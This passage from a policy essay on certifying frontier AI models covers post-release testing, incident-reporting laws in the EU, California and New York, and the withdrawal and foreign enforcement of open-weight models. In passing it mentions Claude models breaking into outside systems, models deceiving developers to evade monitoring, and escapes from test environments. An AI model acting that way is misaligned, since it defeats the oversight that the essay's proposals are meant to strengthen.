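A certificate should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if the developer changes nothing. An AI model, unlike a camera's transmitter, can become more powerful without being modified. Outsiders keep finding ways to get better results from the same weights, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues did with their harness for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Testing after release

A tester can check a released model through an ordinary customer account or through access that the developer supplies. Similarly, someone testing a camera can buy one in a shop or ask the maker to send one.

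A tester with an ordinary account gets what the public gets, and the developer doesn't know which customer is the tester, so it would find it hard to prepare a special version for the test. But the tester can't switch off the filters to see how the model responds without them, can't read the model's hidden reasoning, and can't be certain which version is answering. The developer may also suspend an account that keeps asking how to break into computers. The legal protection for good-faith testing that Brundage and colleagues propose would help here, as long as the tester didn't have to identify the account in advance.

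When the developer supplies access, the tester can keep the model at one exact version, remove its safeguards and inspect the records. Brundage and colleagues consider tests of public products valuable but insufficient, partly because they miss models that the company uses only internally. They want test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests. The tester still has to trust that the model in that environment is the one customers use.

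Using both routes would help to settle that. Suppose the certified model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a test set when the tester uses supplied access. Each week the tester sends 200 similar requests through ordinary accounts and raises an alarm if the model answers six or more. If the refusal rate is still 99 per cent, the model will answer about two requests in a typical week, and a false alarm will occur about once in 60 weeks. If the rate has slipped to 95 per cent, the tester has about a 94 per cent chance of raising the alarm in a given week. These figures assume that the requests are independent, so the tester should vary them.

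The FCC's system retests about one approval in twenty, partly because someone has to obtain each device and put it in a test chamber. AI models don't require this handling, so a tester could cheaply check every released model every week.

Checking that a published model has the same weights as the certified one is easier still when the weights can be downloaded. The tester can compute a digital fingerprint of each file, and if the two match, the weights are identical. Customers of a hosted model can't make this comparison.

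### What developers must report

Surveillance finds only what testers look for, so requiring developers to report what goes wrong also helps. The European Union and California already require this. New York's rules start on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
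| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Ordinary deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline in the Act | 24 hours | 24 hours |
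| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent |

The EU AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague. The Commission's draft guidance on the definition is for high-risk systems, though the law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that developers of general-purpose models could use it as a reference. The Commission published a reporting template for these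 developers on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

A developer that signs the EU's voluntary Code of Practice accepts more detailed duties to track, document and correct incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before deployment. The code therefore covers some of the internal use that a check before release would miss.

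California's definition is narrower. A "critical safety incident" must fall into one of four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
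- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the first category until somebody got hurt. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems would probably not have qualified either, because nobody reported an injury, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the fourth category requires the model to have deceived its own developer. Under the FCC's rules, by contrast, a certifier must report a camera that exceeds the limit even if no neighbour has noticed. AI law could likewise require reports of any stolen weights, any escape from a test environment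 and any failed surveillance test.

New York uses the same four categories but sets a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its own investigation. New York's office must also agree to any change in the three-month schedule for reports on internal use, while in California the developer only has to inform the state.

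The thresholds leave some uncertainty about who has to report. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above California's threshold, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others may have passed it without saying so, and the number has probably grown since then. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies seldom publish how much computing they used.

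The public will learn little from individual reports. California exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the details, and New York's first summary is due in 2028. A regulator needs the details more than the public does, but private testers would benefit from them too, since they could use a failure at one developer to design a test for everyone else's models.

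EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a team to enforce the act on 17 November, and that large developers can already register. Under the version of the law published by the New York State Senate, these developers will also share the cost of running the state's AI office. This resembles the compulsory common fund that would make AI testers more independent, except that the money goes to the regulator rather than to testers.

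### Withdrawing a model

When the FCC revokes a camera's approval, the cameras in people's homes keep working. But a developer that hosts a model on its own computers can turn it off for everybody within minutes, or replace it with an older version, because customers send their requests over the internet and never receive the weights. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said the state could require an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

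Hospitals and other businesses may depend on the model by then, so an order to withdraw it should allow partial measures. The developer could remove one tool, restore a stricter filter or limit access to customers it has checked.

None of this works once the weights are public. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face in early November. For about twelve days the company could have changed its mind. Now anyone can keep a copy, which won't wear out as a camera does.

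Before releasing the model, Moonshot took the precaution of removing security-related material from two stages of training, and it measured the effect on tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material. Maier praises the company for publishing the comparison but notes that the reduction was modest and that 81 per cent is still high. Someone who downloads the weights could also train the model on the removed material, and no certificate can cover every altered copy.

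The company defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that the public has been able to use for at least three months, and that open models help defenders find flaws in old software. It also reports a score of 85.7 per cent for V4.1-Flash, an open model from its competitor DeepSeek. If that score is right, keeping K3.1 Pro's weights private would have denied attackers less than the 81 per cent figure suggests. But this argument lets each developer justify its release by pointing to the previous one, while the general level of capability keeps rising.

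A certificate for downloadable weights therefore has to be harder to get than one for a hosted model. Testers should assume that users will remove every safeguard, and try retraining the model to restore whatever the developer took out. They should finish before the weights go online. A required period of hosted use, longer than Moonshot's twelve days, would give testers and the public time to find problems while the developer can still act on them.

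### Who could enforce against a developer abroad?

Moonshot is in China, and an American regulator that fined it would have the same trouble collecting as the FCC has with foreign companies. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which could cover a Chinese model running on a computer in Manhattan. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only developers with revenue above $500 million are liable for it. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but it faces no fine under the penalty section if it doesn't.

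The EU requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, much as the FCC requires an agent in the United States. The representative gives officials somebody to contact but can't retrieve weights from people who have already downloaded them.

Restricting access to chips is another form of pressure. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Tighter controls might delay the company's next model, but they would not affect the one already in circulation.

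American companies that distribute or run the model are easier to regulate. A regulator could order Hugging Face to remove an uncertified model and forbid cloud companies from offering it to their customers. K3's size makes such orders more effective, because most users would have to rent machines from a data centre to run it. It has 2.8 trillion weights, so a copy stored at four bits per weight takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A criminal could still rent machines in another country, and the orders would become less effective as smaller models became as capable as K3. Only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot to hold back the weights, so American or European regulators would need China's agreement if they wanted every developer to follow a certification rule.
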